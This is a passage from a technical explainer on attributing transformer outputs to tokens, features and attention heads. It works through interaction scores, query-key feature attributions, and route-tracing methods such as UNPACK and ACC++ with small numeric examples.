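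Ren and colleagues list other exceptions, including random noise in the output and tasks that depend on every input, such as deciding whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. For a sequence of 20 ones and zeros, the Möbius transform of this task has about a million terms. The Fourier transform has only one term besides a constant, but that term involves all 20 positions, far more than the five that SPEX can reliably decode. Whether a model's interactions look sparse therefore depends partly on which transform is used.

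### What a list of groups leaves unexplained

Like single scores, interactions depend on what replaces a missing token. The product x₁x₂ from earlier has an interaction of 1 with a baseline of (0, 0), but none with a baseline of (1, 0). SPEX and ProxySPEX replaced words with a token for unknown words, often masking half the text at once. Some of the interactions they found may reflect how the model handles heavily masked text, and a high R² can't rule this out because it is measured on text masked in the same way.

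A list of 200 coefficients is hard to read, and both research groups name this as a limitation. A large coefficient for a group of three words isn't enough to predict the effect of removing one of them, because that effect also depends on every other group containing the word. The surrogate can calculate the effect, so using it to test particular removals may be more useful than reading the list.

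Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single score per pair can't distinguish words that need each other from words that can replace each other. Their proof uses three random bits and an output of 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Knowing two of the bits doesn't help predict the output. Yet the Shapley interaction index gives each pair a score of ¼ or −¼, while Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero. The zeros are correct only if these indices also score triples, because the triple's score then contains the whole effect. If they scored only single words and pairs (ℓ = 2), they would divide the effect among the pairs, as in the A, B, A example. The proof is a good reason to look beyond pairs, but it doesn't count against scores for larger groups.

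Their alternative gives each token three numbers: its smallest contribution across contexts, how much more it contributes alone, and how much more than that it contributes in its best context. For the output, each of the two date sentences from earlier gets 0, 1 and 0, because either one is useful only without the other. "Not" in "not bad" gets −1, 0 and 6, because it raises the output only with "bad". The three numbers are easy to interpret, but they don't identify which other tokens matter, and computing these numbers exactly takes 2ⁿ values of v.

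Since all these methods treat the model as a function of its input, they also can't show where in the model an interaction arises. The 6.31 in the A, B, A example comes from one head tagging B and a later head responding to the tag, but a single neuron that activates only when all three signals are present could produce the same number.

Butler and colleagues took a step towards locating interactions by studying them between attention heads. They switched off random sets of heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on 120 history questions. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for much more of the variation in accuracy in the last three layers than in the first three. ProxySPEX was also better than LASSO at choosing which heads to keep. These results show that heads affect accuracy jointly, but they don't show which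 words the heads connect.

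## What explains where an attention head looks?

Scores for groups of words don't show where in the model the words interact, and methods that freeze attention don't explain why a head attends where it does. Researchers at Anthropic encountered the limits of frozen attention when using attribution graphs, which map the steps of a model's computation on a single prompt.

The nodes of an attribution graph are features, which are directions in the model's hidden vectors. A feature often stands for something a person can name, such as "first name" or "the previous token was 'Aunt'". One way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden vector from a small number of active features. People or language models then name each feature by looking at texts that activate it. The edges of the graph measure how much one feature contributes to a later feature or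 to a logit. The original graphs held attention fixed to keep these contributions linear, so they couldn't show why the heads attended to "Sally" in the earlier "Aunt Sally" prompt.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs

Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with query-key attributions. Their starting point is the attention score xᵢᵀ W xⱼ, where position i supplies the query and position j the key. A sparse autoencoder writes each of the two vectors as a sum,

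x = Σ fₘ dₘ + b + e

where fₘ is the activation of feature m, dₘ is its direction, b is a fixed bias and e is the error, the part of the vector that the features miss. Multiplying out the two sums gives

xᵢᵀ W xⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ(xᵢ) fₙ(xⱼ) · dₘᵀ W dₙ + terms with a bias or an error

Each term in the double sum belongs to one query-side feature and one key-side feature. It is large if both features are active and the head's weights match them strongly, and negative if the pair reduces the head's attention to the key token. If 50 features are active at each position, there are 2,500 such terms, so researchers sort them by size and examine the largest. The expansion is exact if the layer normalisation before the head is treated as linear. Many current models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which makes W depend on the distance between the two tokens.

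A small example uses a version of the "Aunt Sally" prompt in which the aunt is called Mary Sue. The prompt ends at the second "Mary", and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found the features used here, but the numbers are invented. At the second "Mary", the query side, a "Mary" feature has activation 2 and a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has activation 1. At "Sue", the key side, a "token after 'Mary'" feature has activation 1.5 and the aunt-or-uncle feature has activation 2. The query-side "Mary" feature has a weight dₘᵀ W dₙ of 1 with the "token after 'Mary'" feature and 0.05 with the key-side aunt-or-uncle feature. For the query-side aunt-or-uncle feature, the corresponding weights are −0.2 and 0.8.

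| Query side | Key: "token after 'Mary'" | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2 · 1.5 · 1 = 3.0 | 2 · 2 · 0.05 = 0.2 |
| "Name of an aunt or uncle" | 1 · 1.5 · (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 · 2 · 0.8 = 1.6 |

With no bias or error, the attention score is 4.5. Removing the "Mary" feature lowers it by 3.2 and removing the "token after 'Mary'" feature lowers it by 2.7, but removing both lowers it by only 2.9, because the two features share the term of 3.0.

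The table also can't come from giving each feature one number and multiplying. If it did, the product of the two diagonal entries would equal the product of the other two, but these products are 4.8 and −0.06. Kamath and colleagues saw this pattern in the real model, where both matches on the diagonal contributed and the cross terms were weak. Other contributions included one from the query-side bias and general name features, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever the query is.

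### "Aunt Sally"

For the original prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" to the end combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads that contributed most to this copying, roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally". They did this only in the computation of where these heads look, so any head that attended to "Sally" could still copy it. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

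"Sally" only has those features because earlier heads attended from it to "Aunt". The attributions for these heads pair "first name" features on the query side with "title preceding a name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr." The heads then write "the previous token was 'Aunt'" at "Sally". This is the same key-composition as in the A, B, A example, except that the real heads respond to the kind of word as well as the exact word. Kamath and colleagues left out the role of position, which should matter if a text names several aunts.

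The copying therefore depends on both occurrences of "Aunt" and on "Sally". A high score for the first "Aunt" could equally mean that the model was about to copy "Aunt" itself, but the pairs of features show that the first "Aunt" helped the model find "Sally".

Heads can also use a match to change what a word contributes. Haiku outputs "grand" (big) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). When Kamath and colleagues turned down the "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku began to predict "petit" and near-synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". Turning down "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but smaller effect.

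In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) studied an English version of this prompt in GPT-2, after further training had removed all but 0.22% of the model's attention links with almost no loss in prediction quality. Five heads carried 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. These results match Anthropic's less closely than Draye and colleagues suggest, because in GPT-2 the "opposite" features mainly affected the keys, while the queries depended mostly on features for bracketed words. Having fewer links makes the analysis much easier. Over ten attribution graphs, accounting for 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions in the retrained model. But the further training may have reorganised the model's computation, so those pairs may not describe the ordinary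 model.

### The right answer among three

Haiku also received a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It answered "B". The original attribution graph had an edge from the letter "B" in the question to the "B" in the answer, but this edge would look much the same whatever the question was.

The query-key attributions show that the relevant heads attend to tokens where a "correct answer" feature is active, which here are the tokens of option B. Part of the attention score comes from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Another part comes from a query feature that is active when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues turned down the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or option C. The model's answer changed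 accordingly, which supports the explanation.

No fixed score for "1945" could describe this, because whether a date is correct depends on the event in the question. If the question were about the American Civil War, the right answer would be 1865, and the same three options should lead the heads to C. The "correct answer" feature represents the result of combining the date with the event, but how the model computes that result is less clear. The graph shows inputs from features for 1945 as the end of the war and from features for the event in the question, but error terms hide most of the interaction between them.

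### Yellow and red bananas

The clearest interaction comes from a yes-or-no question. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the word is "red". Kamath and colleagues found that one set of heads, which they call concordance heads, attends from the color back to "banana" when the two match. Another set, which they call discordance heads, does so when they don't. The pair of "banana" and "yellow" features raises the attention score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads, and the pair of "banana" and "red" features does the reverse. The researchers had expected the model to work out the color of a banana first and then compare it with the color in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

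Concordance heads turn what they read at "banana" into a feature for plausible properties of things, while discordance heads turn it into a feature for discordant statements. Both features receive edges from similar, fairly generic noun features, so a graph with frozen attention does little to explain why one prompt leads to "Yes" and the other to "No".

Adding strawberries to the example shows why scores for single words must fail here. Suppose the output is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one:

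| | yellow | red |
|---|---|---|
| banana | 1 | −1 |
| strawberry | −1 | 1 |

Between them, the two true statements contain the words "banana", "yellow", "strawberry" and "red", and so do the two false ones. If each word had a fixed score, the true and false statements would have the same total, but their totals are 2 and −2. The best additive fit gives every word a score of zero. A score for each pair of words would describe the table perfectly, but the attributions also show where in the model the comparison takes place.

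To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues kept the prompt about yellow bananas but turned down one "yellow" feature and turned up one "red" feature on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head of either type could also flip the answer, although changing "No" to "Yes" took more scaling. This may be because a statement has to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

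The same heads respond to sums. For "18+5=23?", a query feature for numbers 5 apart interacts with the feature for "5", and the concordance heads attend strongly. When the 5 is changed to a 6, the discordance heads attend strongly instead. Here, too, there was no clear sign that the model computed the sum before checking it.

### Competition between positions

All these attributions explain an attention score before the softmax, but what a head copies depends on the attention weights after it. Suppose a head raises the logit for "English" after "speaks" if the text mentions Vancouver. "Vancouver" has an attention score of 2 and a value of 1, and a resting position has a score and value of 0. The head's output is then 0.88. Now add "Montreal" earlier in the text, with a score of 4 and a value of 0. The output falls to 0.12, although the score of "Vancouver" and every feature pair behind it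 are unchanged. If the value of "Montreal" is −1 instead, the output is −0.75.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) call this an absence rule in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, meaning that one word has its usual effect only if another is missing. They searched for such rules in GPT-2 small by looking for a second key feature that attracts more attention than the first but pushes the output the other way. Even in the first layer, over a quarter of the output features they studied had one. They also found a few counting rules, where the outcome depends on which of two patterns occurs more often. Both kinds of rule are easy to miss when reading texts that activate a feature, because those texts don't include the cases where the feature was suppressed.

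About 100 simple rules of the form "this word, then later that word" were enough to describe most output features fairly well, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was easy because the rules only had to separate the texts with the strongest activations from texts with none.

Kamath and colleagues compute attributions for every position, which includes the competitors, but someone has to search these by hand for the important ones. The size of a term can also mislead. A pair that adds 5 to the score of every position has no effect on the weights, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, saw this problem in Llama-3.1-8B, where the average score between features is negative in almost every layer. These negative averages don't mean the heads attend to little, since the weights always sum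 to 1.

Using only the model's weights, Liu and Deng calculated how much attention each feature would give every other feature in the next layer if each were its own position. They flagged the features that would put over 95% of their attention on just ten others in some head. They then ran the model on the text that activated each flagged feature most, and removed that feature. This changed the flagged head's attention far more than removing another feature active at the same position, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. So the weights can be used to find features that steer attention, at least in texts where those features are at their strongest.

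Other heads partly compensate when researchers intervene on some heads, as in the earlier experiments on self-repair. When Kamath and colleagues held the attention of all other heads fixed in the "Aunt Sally" test, they got the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads. An intervention on one head may therefore have little effect even if the explanation of that head is right.

### Matches without a dictionary of features

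Query-key attributions can only be as good as the features they use. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid trained features altogether. They choose a property, such as the category of a word, and collect pairs of queries and keys that match in this property and pairs that don't, keeping other properties the same as far as possible. For each group they average the matrix q kᵀ, which contains the product of every query entry with every key entry, and then subtract:

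ΔC = average of q kᵀ over matching pairs − average of q kᵀ over non-matching pairs

Suppose queries and keys have two entries, each 1 or −1, and only the first stands for the category. The product of the first entries is 1 in matching pairs and −1 in non-matching pairs. If the second entry varies independently of the category, ΔC is 2 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, which identifies the first entry as the category entry in both queries and keys. In a real head, the property may lie along any direction. A singular value decomposition of ΔC finds the paired query and key directions, and the number of pairs needed to reproduce nearly all of ΔC estimates how many dimensions the property takes up.

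Lee and colleagues first tried this method on small attention heads trained to pick one of 16 items by two hidden properties. The method found the right number of dimensions as long as the two properties together had fewer dimensions than the head. Swapping both properties between the correct item and another one moved all the attention to the other item. When the head had too few dimensions, it packed the properties into shared directions, and the method could no longer separate them cleanly.

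Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B Instruct pick out the members of a category from a list. Each of five categories, including fruits and animals, took up a single dimension. Swapping these five dimensions between two words moved much of the attention from one word to the other, far more than swapping five random dimensions did. The swap didn't move all of the attention, so the heads must also use other information.

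Another test used prompts that put nine objects in nine labelled boxes and asked which box held, for example, the jam. A model can find the box by matching the word "jam" or by using the fact that the jam came second. Lee and colleagues found a separate set of directions for each, with two or three dimensions for the order and nine or ten for the word. Swapping either set moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it.

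Because the attention score is linear in the query when the key is fixed, it splits into a part for order, a part for the word and a remainder:

score = order part + word part + unexplained part

In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, an error that would be hard to see in the final weights. The unexplained part helps check how much the explanation leaves out. But the split between the other two parts depends on which is extracted first, because that part gets any overlap between their directions.

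The main drawback is that researchers have to know what to look for. They could test whether a head matches fruits with fruits, but they probably would not have thought to look for a head that responds when a color and a fruit clash. Query-key attributions can reveal such a pattern without a prior hypothesis, if the autoencoder has learned the relevant features.

### The same heads in other texts

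An explanation that holds for one prompt may describe only a small part of what a head does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for viewing a head's behaviour across many texts and used it to revisit the head that finds the correct option in multiple-choice questions. None of the texts that activated the head most were multiple-choice questions. The head also matched labels in sentiment classification and speakers in dialogue, using different features each time. In every case they examined, the key marked some content as relevant, the query indicated that the model was about to produce that content, and the head copied it. Luger and colleagues think this is probably one general behaviour, but they looked at only a handful of examples.

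Another head does several unrelated things. It helps measure the width of a line of text, connects the parts of long words, and links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits into "1" and "776". The attributions for single years suggested that it would link the tokens of every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested all of these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. The feature pairs behind individual examples had given them the right idea of the mechanism but had not shown its limits.

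A third case involves a head similar to the discordance heads. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to a country when one of them didn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. The head's weights produce this directly by making a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities, even though countries and their cities are similar in the residual stream.

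In ordinary text the pattern was much harder to recognise. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head gave 87% of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The attributions traced this partly to a Zambia feature at "a", which an earlier head had put there after attending to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention to 8%. With 51 other African countries the median was 27%, so the mismatch between countries explains only part of the original 87%. Someone who saw only the attention weights would identify "a" as the source, although the information about Zambia had come from "chikumbuso" through the earlier head.

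## Can whole routes through several layers be traced and scored?

In the passage about Zambia, the information that attracted the head had come from "chikumbuso" through an earlier head. Finding the source took two steps, and other cases can take many more. A complete account would follow every route from the input tokens to the output, but there are far too many to list. At each attention layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through one of the H heads, so L layers allow

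(1 + H)ᴸ

routes. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³. This leaves out the choice of positions and the feed-forward layers. If a route also records whether it enters each head through the query, key or value, each head counts three times, and the number rises to 37¹², or about 6.6 × 10¹⁸.

Adding up the routes is much easier than listing them. With frozen attention, each layer moves information between tokens by matrix multiplication, so one pass through the layers gives each token's total, as in rollout. The number of routes matters only for finding which ones made up the total.

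Most routes may be negligible. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021), which also treats a transformer as a collection of paths, cites an earlier finding that the gradients used to train residual networks came overwhelmingly from short paths. Like transformers, residual networks add each layer's output to a running sum. GPT-2 small has only 9,649 routes through at most two heads. But one of its best-known mechanisms, described below, includes a route through four heads in a row, and there are about 10 million routes of that length.

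### Breaking routes into single steps

Kamath and colleagues avoid long routes by placing features at every layer. In Anthropic's original attribution graphs, a link between two distant features could run through any sequence of the heads in between. With a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, every link joins neighbouring layers and passes through at most one head. Several heads can still carry the same link in parallel, and each head's share is its head loading:

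loadingₕ = fₛ fₜ · (dₜᵀ Mₕ dₛ) · aₕ

Here fₛ and fₜ are the activations of the earlier and later features, dₛ and dₜ are their directions, Mₕ is the head's output-value matrix, and aₕ is its attention weight between the two positions. If the activations are 2 and 1, a head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a match (the term in brackets) of 1.5 has a loading of 2.7, while a head with a weight of 0.1 and a match of 3 has a loading of 0.6. Loadings like these identified the heads that carried "Sally" to the end of the prompt, and query-key feature pairs then explained why those heads attended to it.

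The drawback is that attributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, so a link may hold only for the prompt being studied. Kamath and colleagues also tried building features from the attention layers, but errors accumulated from layer to layer until they dominated the attributions.

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained one such design, the multi-token transcoder, to imitate a whole attention layer. An encoder turns the vector at each position into features. Each feature's activation moves to other positions through that feature's own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns, and a decoder turns the result back into vectors. In an 18-layer model, one of the 100,000 features changed sign at the point where a text negated a negative sentiment, much as "not" negates "bad".

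When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Features also seem to spread across layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate ones. The researchers present these results as preliminary, but if they hold up, a list of routes through single heads may split one process into many pieces that mean little separately. Multi-token transcoders avoid this problem, but they reuse the model's own attention patterns, so they can't show why the heads attend where they do.

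### Following only the strong links

Much of the work on tracing routes uses one task, indirect object identification. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified a circuit of 26 heads that does this in GPT-2 small. They used path patching, which replaces what one component sends to another with what it sends on a different prompt and measures the effect. The circuit works roughly as follows:

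- At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that the name has occurred before. The induction heads rely on previous-token heads for their keys.
- S-inhibition heads copy this signal to the final position through their values.
- The signal changes the queries of the name-mover heads, so that they attend less to "John".
- The name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output.

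Like the second "Lee" in the earlier example, the second "John" affects the answer mainly by redirecting attention.

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, trace such circuits by keeping only the strong links. Their algorithm starts from the final vector in the last layer and computes how much each incoming vector contributes to it, using ALTI's measure of closeness. It drops every link below a threshold, such as 3%, and repeats the step for each vector that remains. Processing a batch of 50 prompts took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an algorithm based on patching. The routes consisted mostly of heads from the known circuit, plus several that appeared on almost every prompt. Those general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for control prompts with three different names.

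This faster method gives less detail. Its measure is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a strong link makes the right answer more or less likely. Chen and colleagues point out that the token scores also don't depend on the predicted word, so "Mary" and "John" would get the same explanation. The method again treats attention weights as constants. S-inhibition heads can still appear in the routes because they write to the final position, but the routes don't show that these heads work by changing queries.

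### How UNPACK divides credit

Chen and colleagues' own method, UNPACK, keeps the sign and also follows queries and keys. It starts with the amount that each component adds to the logit of the predicted word, relative to the average over the vocabulary. For a head at position i, it then divides the credit in three steps:

1. Each position j gets a share proportional to aᵢⱼ (M xⱼ · d). For heads that write directly to the output, d is the direction of the predicted word. For earlier heads, it is the direction of the head's own output. A position whose value points the other way gets negative credit.
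2. The credit of each position is split equally into a third for the value, a third for the key and a third for the query.
3. Each third goes to the earlier components that wrote the relevant vector. The value's third depends on what they contributed to the copied information, and the other two depend on what they contributed to the attention score.

The procedure repeats for those earlier components until all the credit reaches the token embeddings. In a feed-forward layer, neurons take the place of positions, and all of a neuron's credit goes to the components that activated it. The procedure can also start from any component instead of the logit, for example to find the routes into a particular head.

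In the A, B, A example, the last head's 9.65 all comes from position 2, and UNPACK splits it into thirds. B gets 3.22 for the value, and the last A gets 3.22 for the query. The key's 3.22 goes to the layer 1 head that tagged position 2, where UNPACK splits it into thirds again. The first A gets 1.07 for the value and 1.07 for the key, and B gets 1.07 for the query. The totals are 2.14 for the first A, 4.29 for B and 3.22 for the last A.

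These scores don't depend on gradients, so a saturated softmax doesn't absorb the credit for redirecting attention the way it did with AttnLRP. But splitting the credit into equal thirds is a convention. Giving half to the value and a quarter each to the key and query would be just as easy to defend, because it treats the attention weight and the value as equal factors. The table shows how the scores change.

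| Rule | First A | B | Last A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the value (frozen attention) | 0 | 9.65 | 0 |
| Half to the value, a quarter each to key and query | 1.81 | 5.43 | 2.41 |
| Equal thirds (UNPACK) | 2.14 | 4.29 | 3.22 |
| Shapley value | 2.10 | 5.44 | 2.10 |

Every row sums to 9.65, apart from rounding, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. Fixed shares also assign undue credit. B gets 1.07 for its part in determining where the layer 1 head attends, even though that head attends to the previous token whatever the words are.

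An early version of the paper compared giving queries, keys and values a third each with following only the keys. On 100 prompts of the indirect-object task, the correct name ranked first among the words 98 times with all three branches and 58 times with keys alone. This is a good reason to include queries and values, but it doesn't show that a third is the right share for each.

UNPACK also needs a safeguard for when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 10 and −9, the total is 1, so their shares are 1,000% and −900%, and such factors multiply from layer to layer. Chen and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on the denominator. Without it, the scores passed a removal test on only 8 of 15 prompts, about as many as expected by chance. With any of the limits they tried, the scores passed on all 15, so the exact value seems to matter little.

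### Checking the routes against a known circuit

The clearest evidence for UNPACK is that it recovers the connections in the indirect-object circuit, including whether they run through queries, keys or values. On 100 prompts, Chen and colleagues started the recursion from the later head in each connection and ranked the earlier heads by their credit. For the name movers' queries, S-inhibition heads appeared every time, with a median rank of 1. For the name movers' keys, they appeared only 48% of the time, with a median rank of 10. Duplicate-token heads had a median rank of 1 for the S-inhibition heads' values, and previous-token heads had a median rank of 3 for the induction heads' keys.

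These rankings leave out the first-layer heads, which get a lot of credit on every prompt. With them included, the S-inhibition heads fall to a median rank of 3 and the previous-token heads to 7.

The results are less precise for a second circuit, which completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Without the first layer, each group of components named in earlier work had at least one member in the top four. But the median ranks of the six heads that supposedly feed one feed-forward layer ranged from 2 to 31.

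The connection strengths also predict the effects of interventions. Chen and colleagues measured each component's strength by how unevenly it raised the attention scores of different positions, since raising all of them equally changes nothing. They then removed the component's output from the input of all later attention layers. Within a layer, the rank correlation between strength and the damage to the model's predictions was 0.73 to 0.86 in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and 0.72 in the 160-million-parameter model. This supports the measured strengths of single connections, but not the rule for dividing credit along a whole route.

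The evidence for the token scores is weaker. The early version of the paper reported that UNPACK ranked the correct name first on 97% of the 100 GPT-2 prompts. The figure was 76% for the smallest Pythia model and 100% for the four larger ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that a method can do well here just by detecting that the model copied "Mary" from its earlier position. The newest version drops the 97% result and reports that UNPACK passes a test of the scores that replaces tokens in 300 ordinary sentences.

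That test exposed a problem with using raw logits as the output to explain. GPT-2's raw logits are around −100, so methods that conserve relevance attribute a large negative number to the input. AttnLRP's scores for the raw logit passed the test on only 6% of examples. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted the vocabulary's average logit for every method, which can reverse a heat map even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

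### Credit that cancels

Chen and colleagues ran a better test of the circuit by measuring how much the second "John" contributed to predicting "John" instead of "Mary", as a percentage of all positive credit. For comparison, they used prompts with three different names, which don't trigger the suppression of a repeated name.

| Word in GPT-2 small | Share of credit |
|---|---|
| Third name, for predicting itself | 23.9% |
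| Third name, for predicting a different name | 8.7% |
| First "John", for predicting "John" | 22.2% |
| Second "John", for predicting "John" | 7.3% |

The two occurrences of "John" have very different scores, which fits the circuit, because only the second triggers suppression. In all five Pythia models, the first occurrence also got 25 to 81 percentage points more credit than the second. The second occurrence's credit was negative in three models and slightly positive in the other two.

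The GPT-2 result is troubling for someone reading a heat map, though. The second "John" supports its own repetition along some routes and suppresses it along others. When these effects are added up, its 7.3% is close to the 8.7% of an unrelated name. The word that determines which name the model should avoid looks unimportant, for the same reason that "bad" had a Shapley value of zero. Comparison with the control prompts reveals the suppression, but an ordinary heat map includes no such comparison.

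### Signals that made a head attend

Another line of work tries to find what caused each head to attend, without assigning a share of the output to every component. Its starting point is the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix W that combines a head's query and key steps into pairs of directions:

xᵢᵀ W xⱼ = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term is large if the query has a strong component along uₖ and the key has one along vₖ. The fixed number σₖ is the strength of the pair. These directions come from the model's weights, so finding them requires neither a trained autoencoder nor a guess about what the head might match.

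A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) found that 20 or fewer, often just two or three, accounted for a score on the indirect-object task. They ignored the largest set of terms that together added nothing to the score. To trace the remaining terms to earlier heads, they split each pair's strength equally between query and key, which is another convention.

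Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, then looked for signals with a provable effect on attention. Their method, attention-causal communication (ACC), searches for small sets of earlier components and directions such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written along those directions. To keep the calculation linear, ACC replaces the softmax with a position's score minus the average score of the others, which Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, call relative attention.

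Averaging the competitors' scores poorly captures how they affect a position's attention weight. Suppose a position has a score of 4, one competitor also has 4, and eight others have 0. The position's relative attention is 3.56, and its actual weight is 0.47. Lowering the tied competitor's score to 0 raises relative attention only to 4, but nearly doubles the weight to 0.86.

The newer version, ACC++, uses the softmax itself. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) treat every combination of an earlier component and a direction as a candidate signal. They score the candidates with integrated gradients of the attention weight, then remove them from the highest score down until the weight falls below a threshold. On the indirect-object task, the usual threshold for a position that can attend to 20 tokens is 2.5/20 = 0.125. The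 removed candidates are the explanation, and the procedure is then repeated backward through the model, starting with the heads that wrote those signals.

Cumulative removal can find redundant signals that leave-one-out misses. If either of two signals is enough to keep a head attending to a token, removing one changes little, so the procedure then removes the other as well. But Franco and colleagues don't rerun the rest of the model, so their method wouldn't reveal a head that takes over only after another stops attending.

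ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than ACC. On the indirect-object task, the average number of links fell from 639 to 154 for GPT-2 small and from 7,086 to 215 for Gemma-2 2B. Most signals used a single direction. Agreement with known circuits stayed about the same, which suggests that many of ACC's extra links were unnecessary. Changing the selected signals affected the model's answers more than changing random ones did, although it barely altered the vectors at those positions.

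The graphs show that the indirect-object task doesn't have one fixed circuit. In GPT-2 small, the prompts form two clusters, depending on whether the right name comes first or second. The same name-mover head receives very different signals in the two cases. When the right name comes second, the head responds to a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, the descriptions are vaguer, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". In Pythia-160M, the circuits vary with the wording of the prompt. Averaging a circuit over many prompts can hide such differences.

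The labels deserve some caution. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if a language model accepted its description more often for texts that activated the signal than for random texts, a test that a vague description can pass. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

A larger gap is that ACC++ does not trace signals back through feed-forward layers. When Gemma-2 2B completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", a head moves "Austin" from the position of "Dallas" to the end. The head attends to "Dallas" partly because the feed-forward layer in layer 17 wrote a signal for geographic associations at "is". The graph doesn't show which earlier components caused that layer to write this signal. So ACC++ can explain much of why the head attended to "Dallas", but it can't fully divide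 the credit among the words of the prompt.

### Large contributions with no effect on the task

UNPACK measures what components contributed in the original run, which can differ from their causal effect on a task. In the indirect-object task, one duplicate-token head supplied 4.39% of the credit flowing into the S-inhibition heads, but only 0.21% on prompts with three different names. A head in the first layer supplied about 14% on both kinds of prompt. Components from the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared in the routes 30 to 70 percentage points less often on prompts without a repeated name, while those in the first layer appeared about as often as before.

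Chen and colleagues compare the first-layer heads to a bias term, but the model may still need them. Patching compares two prompts, so a component that does the same thing on both has no measured effect, even if deleting it would ruin the output. UNPACK can calculate credit without a second prompt, but finding out which credit is specific to the task still requires one.

The choice of that second prompt affects the result, much as the choice of baseline does in token-level attribution. In the task with years, Ferrando and Voita found that all the important heads stayed important when the first year ended in "01", because almost any later year still has to be larger. When it ended in "00", the heads that compare years became less important. Patching therefore measures a difference between two particular prompts, and a different pair can give a different circuit.

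### Adding the routes up again

Summing routes gives tokens credit for redirecting attention, which frozen attention can't do, but the sum doesn't reliably predict what happens when a token is masked. In the A, B, A example, UNPACK gives the first A a score of 2.14, but masking that token lowers the logit by 6.31. Changing the fixed shares could correct one such prediction but not all of them, because no three scores can match the effect of every masking in that example.

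The routes also interact. In the last head, the value, key and query routes each have a score of 3.22. Cutting the key route removes the match and lowers the logit by 6.31. Cutting the query route has the same effect, and so does cutting both. Cutting the value route lowers the logit by the full 9.65. Adding scores for routes therefore has the same problem as adding scores for tokens, because wherever the model multiplies two signals, the scoring still has to divide one effect between them.

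However, the division isn't always necessary inside the network. If we know that the tag and the final A interact in one attention score, we can report them as a pair worth 6.31 and test that claim by removing either one. The problem returns when a heat map requires separate numbers for the two As.
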